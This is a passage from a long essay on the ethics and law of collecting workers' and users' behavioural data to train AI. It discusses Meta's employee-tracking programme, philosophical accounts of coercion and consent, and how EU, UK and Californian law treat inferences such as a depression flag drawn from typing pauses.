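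The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that Meta collect no such data from employees, contractors or interns for training AI. The petitioners thought the software would inevitably pick up health information and social security numbers. They also complained that Meta had let some executives opt out and had not shown them a completed privacy review. Bosworth had said that the project had passed one of "the usual kind", and Meta may have completed it without showing it to the staff. According to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026), employees put up flyers in several American offices in May calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and some of their British colleagues were trying to form a union.

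Meta loosened the program in early June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in the AI division, announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) lists three groups who could get a full exemption: remote workers with slow internet connections, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who can't easily keep a laptop plugged in, because the software drained batteries. It lists no exemption for employees who simply objected to being recorded.

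A pause button is also hard to use well, because the employee has to know in advance when something private will appear. She can pause the recording before booking a doctor's appointment, but she can't predict when a colleague will message her about a miscarriage.

On 22 June an engineer reported that anyone inside Meta could open "employee data across 45,000 hive tables", which are database tables built for very large datasets. The tables contained private conversations, full prompts and "people and performance data", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards set in its own privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but it paused the programme the same day, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program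 Following Internal Data Leak*.

The leak weakened Meta's best assurance to its staff, a promise not to use the recordings in performance reviews. There is no evidence that Meta broke this promise, but a manager who can open the tables can read them before writing a review, whatever the official purpose of the data.

In September 2026 the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had collected more than 1,800 signatures. Meta had not disclosed whether it had trained any model on the data.

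### Offers and threats

Informed consent requires that nobody else substantially control the person's decision. Meta did not ask its employees to decide, so they could have consented only by staying in their jobs. Whether staying counts as consent depends partly on whether Meta had made them an offer or a threat.

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguishes offers from threats by whether the proposed consequences would make a person better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. An employee who turns down $1,000 to be recorded for a month is no worse off than before, but one who is told "let us record you or find another job" loses her job if she refuses. Meta's programme looks like the second case.

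Meta could reply that employers change the terms of work all the time. Nobody calls it a threat when a company makes everyone use new software for travel expenses, although people who refuse may eventually lose their jobs. On this view, the baseline for judging whether something is a threat already includes the employer's right to decide how people use its laptops.

Nozick saw more than one way to make the comparison. He imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what anyone owes him. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer concludes that the second comparison matters. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable choice but to accept.

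If Wertheimer is right, we can't tell whether Meta coerced its employees without first deciding whether they had a right not to be recorded. Employees have no right to choose their expenses software. They have little claim to secrecy about how they use a dropdown menu, but a much stronger one about private conversations and deleted drafts. On his view, Meta can't defend the recording by pointing out that people stayed, because staying counts as agreement only if it was acceptable to make them choose between being recorded and leaving.

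### The cost of leaving

Meta's engineers are well paid and could, in principle, work somewhere else. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a choice between unpleasant options is still voluntary if the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. Serena Olsaretti disagrees. In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), she argues that a choice is involuntary if someone makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. In her example, Daisy lives in a city in a desert. She is free to leave and would like to, but she would die in the desert, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electric fence. She can't leave, but she stays voluntarily because the city has everything she wants.

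Some employees can leave Meta much more easily than others. An engineer with savings and an offer from a competitor can leave fairly easily. An engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change visa status or leave the country, and in May 2026 she would have been competing for jobs with thousands of former colleagues. Although Meta collected the same kind of recordings from both, the first engineer may have agreed to the recording by staying, while the second probably just put up with it.

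Some employers use a prompt to avoid this problem. Suppose a laptop displays a notice that the company will record keystrokes, and the only button reads "I agree". The employee can't start work until she clicks it. Her click shows that she probably saw the notice, but it isn't evidence that she agreed, because someone who strongly objected would have had to click it too. For a click to show agreement, the prompt needs a second button that lets her refuse without bad consequences.

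New York law treats this kind of click as an acknowledgement, which is more accurate than calling it consent. Since 2022, private employers there who monitor employees' email or internet use have had to notify new employees in writing and have them acknowledge the notice. The acknowledgement shows only that the person has been told. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy at work*, says that American federal law does not limit the surveillance of workers and that states at most require employers to inform them in general terms. This is slightly too strong, since federal wiretap law also applies at work. But that law has an exception for consent, and employers often rely on a policy that people accept along with the job.

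### Why European law rarely accepts employees' consent

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, calls it "problematic" for employers to rely on consent. Employees depend on their employer, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing negative consequences.

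This reasoning doesn't assume that the employer means harm. Suppose Ruth, who decides how many hours Imran works at the bakery, asks him whether software there may record how he types up orders. She wouldn't mind if he said no, but he can't be sure of that, so he may say yes to be safe. Ruth would then believe that he had agreed freely, and he would have little reason to correct her.

The Board does allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Those who do mind get an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends, so the consent of those who stay is valid. It also helps that everybody can see the camera and that the film has nothing to do with their job performance.

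In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employee's silence was not consent either. A web developer's employer had announced that it would log all use of its systems, and he didn't object. The employer then installed a program that recorded his keystrokes and took screenshots, and dismissed him after finding that he had done private work in office hours. The court held that the employer couldn't use the recordings because it had no concrete suspicion of serious misconduct when it installed the program.

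An employer could instead rely on legitimate interests, as GitHub does in Europe, but that basis probably wouldn't cover keystroke logging either. In its *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, considered software for monitoring people who work from home. It thought an employer was very unlikely to have a legitimate interest in recording keystrokes and mouse movements, because doing so was disproportionate.

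Meta could argue that its case was different because it wanted to learn how people use software, not to check on anyone in particular. That difference in purpose is real, and it might help Meta when a regulator balances the company's interests against the employees'. But the recordings were at least as detailed as those the Working Party had in mind, and the leak showed how easily a manager could see them. Valerio De Stefano, another law professor quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore, thinks European law would probably prohibit such monitoring.

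### European employees on American screens

Meta said it installed the software only on the computers of employees in the United States. Platformer suggested that those employees had no way to opt out while working there.

The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) reports that Reuters saw internal documents showing that the software on American employees' laptops captured their messages with people outside the United States. If an engineer in California chatted with a colleague in Dublin, Meta could record both sides of the conversation. It could also record emails from European customers. Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws* says only that the tool could capture such messages, so it isn't clear how many Meta kept.

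The Austrian privacy organisation NOYB argues that this breaks the GDPR's rule on purpose limitation, under which a company may not reuse personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. The colleague in Dublin wrote her message to get an answer from California. According to The Next Web, Meta considers the capture of European messages accidental, while NOYB replies that capture that happens with every email and chat can't be called incidental. NOYB has the better argument, because Meta must have known that its American employees write to Europeans. As of 1 June, the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, had not opened a formal investigation.

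The colleague in Dublin was in some ways worse off than the American employees. She could not pause the recording, because the button was on someone else's laptop, and she might not have known that her messages were being recorded. Imran is in a similar position when Ruth's microphone picks up his sigh.

### Paying people or asking for volunteers

Meta could have paid employees extra for their recordings. A salary buys the spreadsheet an employee produces, but it is less obvious that it buys a detailed record of how she produces it, especially if the company will use the record to do without her. Meta might answer that it already pays employees and that what they do at work belongs to the company. Extra pay would at least turn the demand into an offer, provided that employees who declined kept their jobs on the same terms.

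The problem with paying employees for their recordings is that each can sell only her own, but the resulting agent affects them all. Suppose a company has 1,000 accountants and needs recordings from 300 to train an agent. It offers $2,000 to each accountant who signs up. If it succeeds, the accountants lose an average of $10,000 each in future earnings, whether or not they signed. One person's signature is very unlikely to decide whether the company gets to 300, so each accountant is $2,000 better off if she signs. If they all reason this way, they all sign and end up an average of $8,000 worse off than if nobody had. Each has agreed freely, without being threatened or deceived, to something they had good reason to refuse as a group.

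Asking for volunteers, as Meta has indicated it would do if it revived the programme, removes the most obvious objection to MCI. But the choice is not entirely free if employees think their managers will notice who volunteered. Futurism reports that Meta expects its employees to use AI tools as much as possible and now considers this in performance reviews. Refusing to help train AI there could look like a bad attitude, particularly during layoffs. The European Data Protection Board's film crew example suggests asking whether somebody who says no would be in exactly the same position afterwards. Meta could come closer to meeting that test by having an outside organisation run the sign-up and not telling managers who had joined.

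Meta could also hire people to be recorded. A contractor who takes a job demonstrating software knows what she is selling, and she can turn the job down without losing anything she already has. Zuckerberg objected that contractors are less able than Meta's own staff. A more serious objection is that contractors often need the money more and have fewer alternatives. Platformer notes that Meta's content moderators and data labellers have long worked under closer surveillance than its engineers. If Meta recorded workers like these instead, it would probably face fewer petitions, but that would not show that the workers had agreed more freely.

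### Bargaining and works councils

The accountants could avoid their problem by negotiating together. They might refuse, demand more than the $10,000 each of them stands to lose, or ask for a guarantee that nobody will lose their job to the agent. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997, in a case about Colgate-Palmolive, that an employer must bargain with a union before installing hidden cameras at work. But this duty exists only where employees have a union. Federal law also protects many non-union employees from being fired for signing a petition about working conditions, but it doesn't require employers to negotiate with them.

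One objection to collective bargaining is that a majority can give away something that belongs to each individual. A union might accept keystroke recording in return for higher pay, and an employee who voted against the deal would be recorded anyway. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA partly addressed this problem in its 2023 contract with the film and television studios. The contract sets minimum conditions for making digital replicas of actors, but a studio must still get the consent of each actor it wants to copy. An actor can refuse, though a studio may prefer to cast actors who say yes.

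In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so an employer needs the council's agreement or a decision by an arbitration board to introduce it. Since 2021 the council has also been entitled to an outside expert when it has to assess AI. Under these rules Bosworth could not simply have announced that there was no opt-out.

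In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a works council agreement on processing employees' data must comply with the GDPR's general rules, and that judges can review it fully. The case concerned a German company that had relied on such an agreement to load employees' data into new personnel software for testing. So if recording keystrokes is disproportionate, a works council's agreement doesn't change that. This protects employees who were outvoted, but it also means that an employer can negotiate for months and still not know whether the programme is lawful.

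Neither a union nor a works council can consent on behalf of the customer or foreign colleague whose message appears on the screen. Meta could largely avoid this problem by recording people while they did set tasks on a separate computer with invented emails and documents. According to Common Dreams, Zuckerberg suggested something similar at the April meeting, when he talked about employees building tools and solving tasks to teach models to code. But people may behave differently when they know a task is staged, and the recordings would contain fewer of the interruptions and mistakes of a normal working day. That could matter for teaching an agent when people feel the need to step in, but it should matter much less for teaching it to use a dropdown menu, which works the same way in an invented spreadsheet as in a real one.

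## European and Californian law on inferences

Suppose the developer of Ruth's assistant records how fast she types and how long she pauses. Over a few weeks, her typing slows and her pauses get longer. She may be tired or have hurt her hand, but people may also type more slowly when they are depressed. A system could infer from these timings that Ruth may be depressed, which she has told nobody and may not have realised herself.

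Such an inference would often be wrong. In *Touchscreen typing pattern analysis for remote detection of the depressive tendency* (2019), Mastoras and colleagues tested a classifier on the phone typing of 25 people. It correctly identified about 82% of those with signs of depression and about 86% of those without. If it did as well on 1,000 users, 50 of whom were depressed, it would flag 41 of the 50 along with 133 people who were not depressed, so fewer than one in four of the people it flagged would be depressed.

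The developer might keep a *log* of the timings and use it only to train the assistant to write better drafts, counting a long pause against a draft. Or they might also run a classifier on the log and put a *flag* on Ruth's account to mark her as possibly depressed.

### When an inference is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The log qualifies if the developer can connect it to Ruth. The flag is a less obvious case because Ruth didn't supply it.

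The EU's Court of Justice at first seemed to exclude some conclusions about people from the definition of personal data. *YS and Others* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits and wanted to see the internal documents in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check whether data about them are correct and lawfully handled. An applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way, and letting her read it would use data protection law to create a right to see government documents.

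Three years later, the Court took a broader view in *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had repeatedly failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. The definition includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The Court added that Nowak's right to have errors corrected did not let him improve his answers after the exam.

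The flag is much more like an examiner's comment than like the legal analysis in *YS*. Like that analysis, it applies a general rule to a particular case, but it also assesses Ruth herself. It is personal data even if it is wrong, because otherwise people would lose the right to correct false information about themselves.

The GDPR would still apply to a developer who replaced Ruth's name with a code but kept the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people concerned, but not for a recipient who can't. A contractor who trained a model on the coded timings without the key might therefore fall outside the GDPR.

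### Data that reveal something indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special category data, such as data about health or sexuality, unless an exception applies. For a commercial assistant, explicit consent is usually the only realistic exception. Legitimate interests are not an exception. If Ruth's timings count as health data, the developer will almost certainly need her explicit consent.

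The Court has interpreted these categories very broadly. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. According to Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference*, the case reached the Court after one head, known as OT, was penalised for not filing a declaration. Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* explains that the Court had to decide whether a partner's name is special category data because readers could infer someone's sexual orientation from it, even if wrongly.

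In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred. The article refers to data "revealing" certain matters, and data can reveal something that a reader has to deduce. For health and sexuality, the article instead refers to data "concerning" them, which might suggest that a closer connection is required. The Court rejected this reading because it would protect some sensitive matters less than others. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* summarises the ruling as requiring only that data are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information.

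*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose from an order by Germany's competition authority that prohibited Facebook from combining people's accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps without their consent. The Court held that such data can fall under Article 9 if someone visits a site related to a sensitive matter, such as a gay dating site, and registers or orders something there. This holds even if the information revealed is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set.

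In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued to stop the sales until he obtained customers' explicit consent to process their order data. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders were not health data (Fratini, 2024), partly because people often buy medicine for someone else.

The Court disagreed with Szpunar. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* explains that an order is health data if it lets someone link a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* quotes the Court as saying that it is enough for the customer to be the intended user "with a certain degree of probability". The Court did not say how probable this has to be.

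Under these rulings, the flag on Ruth's account is clearly health data because it is a claim about her mental health. Under *Bundeskartellamt*, it doesn't matter that the classifier is usually wrong about the people it flags.

The typing log is a harder case. A developer who never looks for depression can't rely on that, since the Court held that the company's aim is irrelevant. But in all three cases an ordinary person could have drawn the inference from common knowledge, such as what a gay dating site is for. Nobody can diagnose depression from a column of pause lengths without a trained model. If it were enough that such a model exists somewhere, almost any record of behaviour would be health data. Daniel Solove similarly argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes it impossible to draw a useful line between sensitive and ordinary data. A court would therefore have good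 reason not to extend these rulings to an ordinary typing log, but the rulings don't clearly prevent it from doing so.

### The British test of intention

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, but its courts don't have to follow later judgments from the Court of Justice, such as *OT*. Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) therefore describes *OT* as case law "of a post-Brexit variety".

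The UK's data protection regulator uses a narrower test, based mainly on what the organisation intends. Under its guidance, an organisation processes special category data if it intends to infer something about a sensitive matter, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference. The flag meets this test, but the log doesn't, as long as the developer uses the timings only to judge drafts.

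This is much easier to apply, because a developer knows what they are trying to infer but can't know everything that someone could infer from the data. It also avoids an odd result of the EU approach, under which a developer might have to ask Ruth for explicit consent to process her health data even when they have no interest in her health.

The British test is weak because the risk to Ruth doesn't depend only on the developer's intentions. A thief who stole the log could run a classifier on it, and so could a company that bought the developer's business. The developer may also change their mind. The guidance would then treat the timings as special category data from that point on, but the developer would already have them.

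### Legitimate interests and reasonable expectations

Even if the log is not health data, the developer needs a legal basis for training on it. GitHub relies on legitimate interests in Europe, and so could they. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, sets out three conditions for using this basis to train AI on scraped data, and the same conditions apply to other data:

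1. The company or someone else has a legitimate interest.
2. The company needs to process the data for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

Wanting to write better drafts easily satisfies the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but noted that the association could have asked its members first. Ruth's developer could ask her too. The ability to ask can't decide every case, because a company that deals directly with people can nearly always ask them, and legitimate interests would then be of little use as a legal basis. But it counts against the developer if asking would be easy and would still produce enough data.

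The third condition is the balancing test. A company has to consider how sensitive the data are, how using them could affect people, and what those people can reasonably expect at the time and in the setting in which it collects their data. Ruth expects the developer to store her messages, but she probably doesn't expect it to time her silences and train on those timings.

In *Bundeskartellamt*, the Court accepted that improving a product might be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could justify Facebook's tracking, given its scale, its effect on users and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. Ruth's developer has a better case because they record only what happens in their own app, whereas Facebook tracked people across the web, although Ruth may not expect the recording either.

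The Board gave more detailed advice in Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish regulator. It said that companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interests to develop and deploy AI models, but must show this case by case. What people can expect depends partly on their relationship with the company, the kind of service and the context in which the company collected the data. Telling people about the training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean they can expect it. This limit is sensible because a company could otherwise make almost any practice "expected" by announcing it in a document few people read.

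The Board also listed measures that can shift the balance in a company's favour, such as removing identifiers, waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to delete the data or, in some cases, the model itself. That is a stronger remedy than the one the Chilean court ordered against Emotiv. The Opinion does not deal with special category data.

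In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It found that Meta's legitimate interests outweighed those of users, partly because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Ruth has not published her pauses, so her developer can't use the first argument. They could probably still train on the log if they told her clearly that they use the timing of her pauses, made it easy to opt out and deleted the timings soon afterwards. They probably couldn't if they disclosed the practice only as "usage data" in a privacy policy.

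### The fate of Article 88c

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, unless people's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. Companies would have had to minimise the data they used, be more open about it and give people an unconditional right to object.

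Another new provision, Article 9(2)(k), would have allowed some special category data to remain in training sets if companies had collected them incidentally. A leaked draft had also limited special categories to data that *directly* reveal a sensitive trait, which would have largely reversed *OT*. The Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal.

CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, welcomed Article 88c because legal uncertainty had held back AI development in Europe. According to Agence Europe (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the new rule in a joint opinion in February 2026, provided that it came with safeguards.

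The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was initially more hostile than the regulators. Its compromise text of 15 April rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection as final, but Tar and Newman (2026) reported that a Council text of 21 May again suggested that AI development could rely on legitimate interests.

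The Council at first put this rule in a recital, an introductory passage that helps people interpret a law but is not binding. Business groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital would not give them enough certainty. By late September, a leaked draft had moved the rule back into the main text as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, criticised the draft for dropping several of the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object.

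The final compromise restored a right to object, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Spain still wanted companies to justify using real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia still thought the GDPR should not contain a special rule for one technology.

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that Article 88bis allows companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, but keeps the balancing test. The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

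NOYB, in *AI* (2026), calls this a "digital expropriation" and overstates its effect by saying that processing for AI would automatically be lawful. A company would still have to balance its interests against those of the people concerned. But NOYB is right that the text adds little protection, since its safeguards are already in the GDPR. The teachers' unions make the better argument that a special article could lead courts and regulators to presume that AI training is valuable, and so tilt the balance towards companies in practice.

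The right to object is also weaker in the Council's version than in the Commission's. Under Article 21, people generally have to give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Ruth might have to explain why she in particular minds someone timing her pauses. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that an objection would not undo training that had already taken place.

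The Council's exception for special category data covers only data that end up in training sets incidentally. A company that finds such data has to delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, prevent them from appearing in the model's output or reaching anyone else. The exception would bring EU law a little closer to the British test by making it matter whether the company meant to collect the data. It would not cover the flag, which the developer creates on purpose. It might not cover the log either, because a timing attached to every message is not really incidental.

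The Board has suggested a similar exception under existing law. As Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* (2026), it would apply only if four conditions hold: the processing resembles what a search engine does, the company did not mean to collect sensitive data, it could not easily have known in advance that it would collect them, and it takes steps to prevent the data from spreading. A developer logging their own users' typing would not meet the first condition, because such logging does not resemble what a search engine does.

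By early December 2026 none of this was law. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although NOYB describes Germany as a supporter. Germany had been pushing for greater changes to the GDPR, which may explain the discrepancy. Parliament expected to agree its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. According to Ströbele Romero, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, ruled out compromises on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla, wanted "real" deregulation. They also had more than 1,500 proposed amendments to work through.

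### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think that the GDPR protects people's data much better than it protects them from conclusions drawn from it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they say that companies can infer depression, among other things, from how people use social media.

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that even if an inference counts as personal data, people have weaker rights over it. Ruth can transfer the data she provided to another company, but not what the developer inferred from it. She can ask for a correction, but it is hard to prove that a prediction or an opinion is wrong. The developer may refuse to explain the inference because the method is a trade secret. The Court said in *YS* that data protection law is not meant to ensure that officials decide correctly. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that people who want to challenge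 the reasoning behind an inference have to look to other laws, but often no such law applies to private companies.

Their proposed right would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that companies use for important decisions although they are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
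2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The flag would probably fail on all three counts. Typing speed is a questionable basis for an inference about health, because people don't expect it to reveal anything and can't easily control it. An assistant doesn't need to know whether Ruth is depressed to write to her flour supplier. And the classifier would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. The answers might be different for an app that Ruth had installed to monitor her mood, if a doctor checked the result.

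The GDPR arguably already requires much of this. Companies must process data fairly, keep them accurate, and assess high-risk processing in advance. The Court has also strengthened people's rights since 2019. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an explanation of how such a decision came about, and that a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. These rulings narrow the gap, but they apply only to automated decisions with serious effects, so they probably wouldn't cover a flag that merely changed the tone of Ruth's assistant.

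"Acceptable" is also vague. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave much of its meaning to regulators and to standards for each industry, so a company might not know in advance whether its reasons were good enough. Requiring accuracy could also make the classifier more intrusive, because the easiest way to make it more reliable would be to collect more data about Ruth, such as her voice and sleep.

The most serious difficulty in applying the right to AI assistants is that there may be no separate inference to justify. A model trained on the log might learn to write shorter, gentler drafts for slow typists without anyone labelling them as depressed. The right works well against a company that flags accounts, but a developer can't explain an inference they don't know the model is making. The developer could still test whether the model treats slow typists differently, and a version of the right suited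 to these models would have to require such tests.

Philosophers who think, as Mainz does, that anyone may draw conclusions from legitimately obtained information would reject the right altogether. But the proposal allows any inference that a company can justify, so it doesn't depend on the opposite view that unwanted inferences always violate privacy.

### California's rule

California's privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, includes some inferences in its definition of personal information. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see inferences the business generated itself if two conditions hold. The business must have drawn the inference from one of the kinds of information the law lists, and it must use the inference to create a profile of the person, for example of their preferences,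 psychological trends or behaviour.

This applies even if the business produced the inference internally or drew it from public records, which are not themselves personal information. But an inference that doesn't contribute to a profile is exempt. Bonta's example was a business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel. He also said that a business doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind an inference if the algorithm is a trade secret, but it can't withhold the inference merely by asserting that the inference is a trade secret. The opinion doesn't bind the courts.

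Ruth would therefore have a right to see the flag. She might also have a right to see a note that she dislikes long drafts, if the developer stored it to tailor future drafts to her. She is less likely to have a right to see a single zero in a training set, because the developer isn't using it to build a profile of her.

California originally gave people the right to see inferences about themselves but little power over those inferences. They could have a business delete information it had collected *from* them, which doesn't obviously include the business's own conclusions. Amendments that took effect in 2023 added a right to correct inaccurate information and a right to limit the use of sensitive information, including health information. The right to limit applies only if the business processes sensitive information to infer characteristics about someone. California thus considers the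 company's purpose, much as the British regulator does, so Ruth could limit how the developer used the flag but not how it used the log.

Since 2025, California law has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, so information doesn't necessarily stop being personal once a model has absorbed it. State regulations in force since January 2026 also require businesses to assess the risks before processing sensitive personal information. This is the closest California comes to the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt want, although businesses do not have to show the assessment to the people concerned.

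California has also taken action over what data imply. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims by the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, including that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, some of which suggested that the reader had recently received a diagnosis. Bonta treated the titles as revealing even though a reader might have been looking something up for a friend. He argued that readers would not expect the website to use their data in this way. Because Healthline settled, no court ruled on the argument.

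### Ruth's typing under each set of rules

| | Log used to train the assistant | Flag for possible depression |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Legitimate interests may be enough, unless the timings count as health data | Explicit consent, in practice |
| UK regulator's test | Legitimate interests may be enough | Explicit consent, in practice |
| California | No consent, but the use must fit what Ruth was told or could expect | No prior consent, but Ruth can see it, correct it and limit its use |
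| Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal | Probably no special justification | A justification in advance, which would probably fail |

European and Californian law differ most on the flag. A European developer would have to ask Ruth before trying to find out whether she is depressed, while a Californian developer could do it without asking. Ruth's rights in California would help her only if she suspected that the flag existed.

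All these rules are more lenient about the log, so it matters what happens if the developer later wants to derive a flag from it. In the EU and the UK, looking for depression in timings collected to improve drafts would almost certainly breach the purpose limitation rule. California also restricts new uses that people would not reasonably expect. But Ruth would struggle to detect a breach of any of these rules, because the developer could run the classifier on the old log without collecting anything new from her.

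## The cases compared through contextual integrity

Some provisions of European and Californian law depend on what people could reasonably expect a company to do with their data. Contextual integrity is a theory of where such expectations come from and when they deserve respect. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, where they have kept nothing secret. Because the theory describes every case in the same terms, it is also convenient for comparing sighs, deleted drafts and keystrokes.

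### Five elements and three evaluations

For Nissenbaum, privacy depends on whether information goes where it should, rather than on secrecy or control. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor's office, where it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary.

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes a flow by five elements:

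- the sender
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information flows, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or a judge's warrant

Leaving out one of the parameters can hide a change. A street camera's owner who says that it films only what any passer-by could see leaves out the transmission principle, which has changed because the looking is no longer mutual. People in the street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

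Consent is one transmission principle among many. Citizens must tell the tax authority what they earn whether or not they agree to, and Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy in that.

The next step is to compare the flow with the norms of its setting. In their online *Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Yan Shvartzshnaider distinguish three outcomes. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it departs from them, there is a presumption against it. If no existing norm covers it, there is a *lacuna*. In the last two cases, one evaluates how the practice affects people's interests, then wider values such as fairness and freedom, and finally the purposes of the setting.

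The last evaluation is the most distinctive. Medical confidentiality protects patients from embarrassment, but Nissenbaum adds that patients who feared leaks might lie to their doctors or stay away, which would endanger other people's health too. Protecting other people's health can also weigh against a patient's privacy, as when doctors report an infectious disease to public health officials.

### A sigh in the kitchen

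Suppose Ruth is cooking at home with her daughter and asks a smart speaker for a soup recipe. The speaker starts with a long introduction, and she sighs. The company that makes the speaker keeps a recording of the sigh, labels it as dissatisfaction, and uses it to train a voice model that it sells to call centres.

Ruth is the subject and the company is the recipient. The type of information is a sigh or, after labelling, the fact that Ruth was dissatisfied. The transmission principle is roughly "whatever the microphone picks up". The sender is harder to identify.

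A home has unwritten informational norms. Anyone in the kitchen may hear the sigh and ask what is wrong, but a guest who recorded it would seem very odd. The company departs from these norms because it is not a member of the household and, unlike the piano teacher, it keeps the sound and lets Ruth learn nothing comparable about the company. There is therefore a presumption against what it does.

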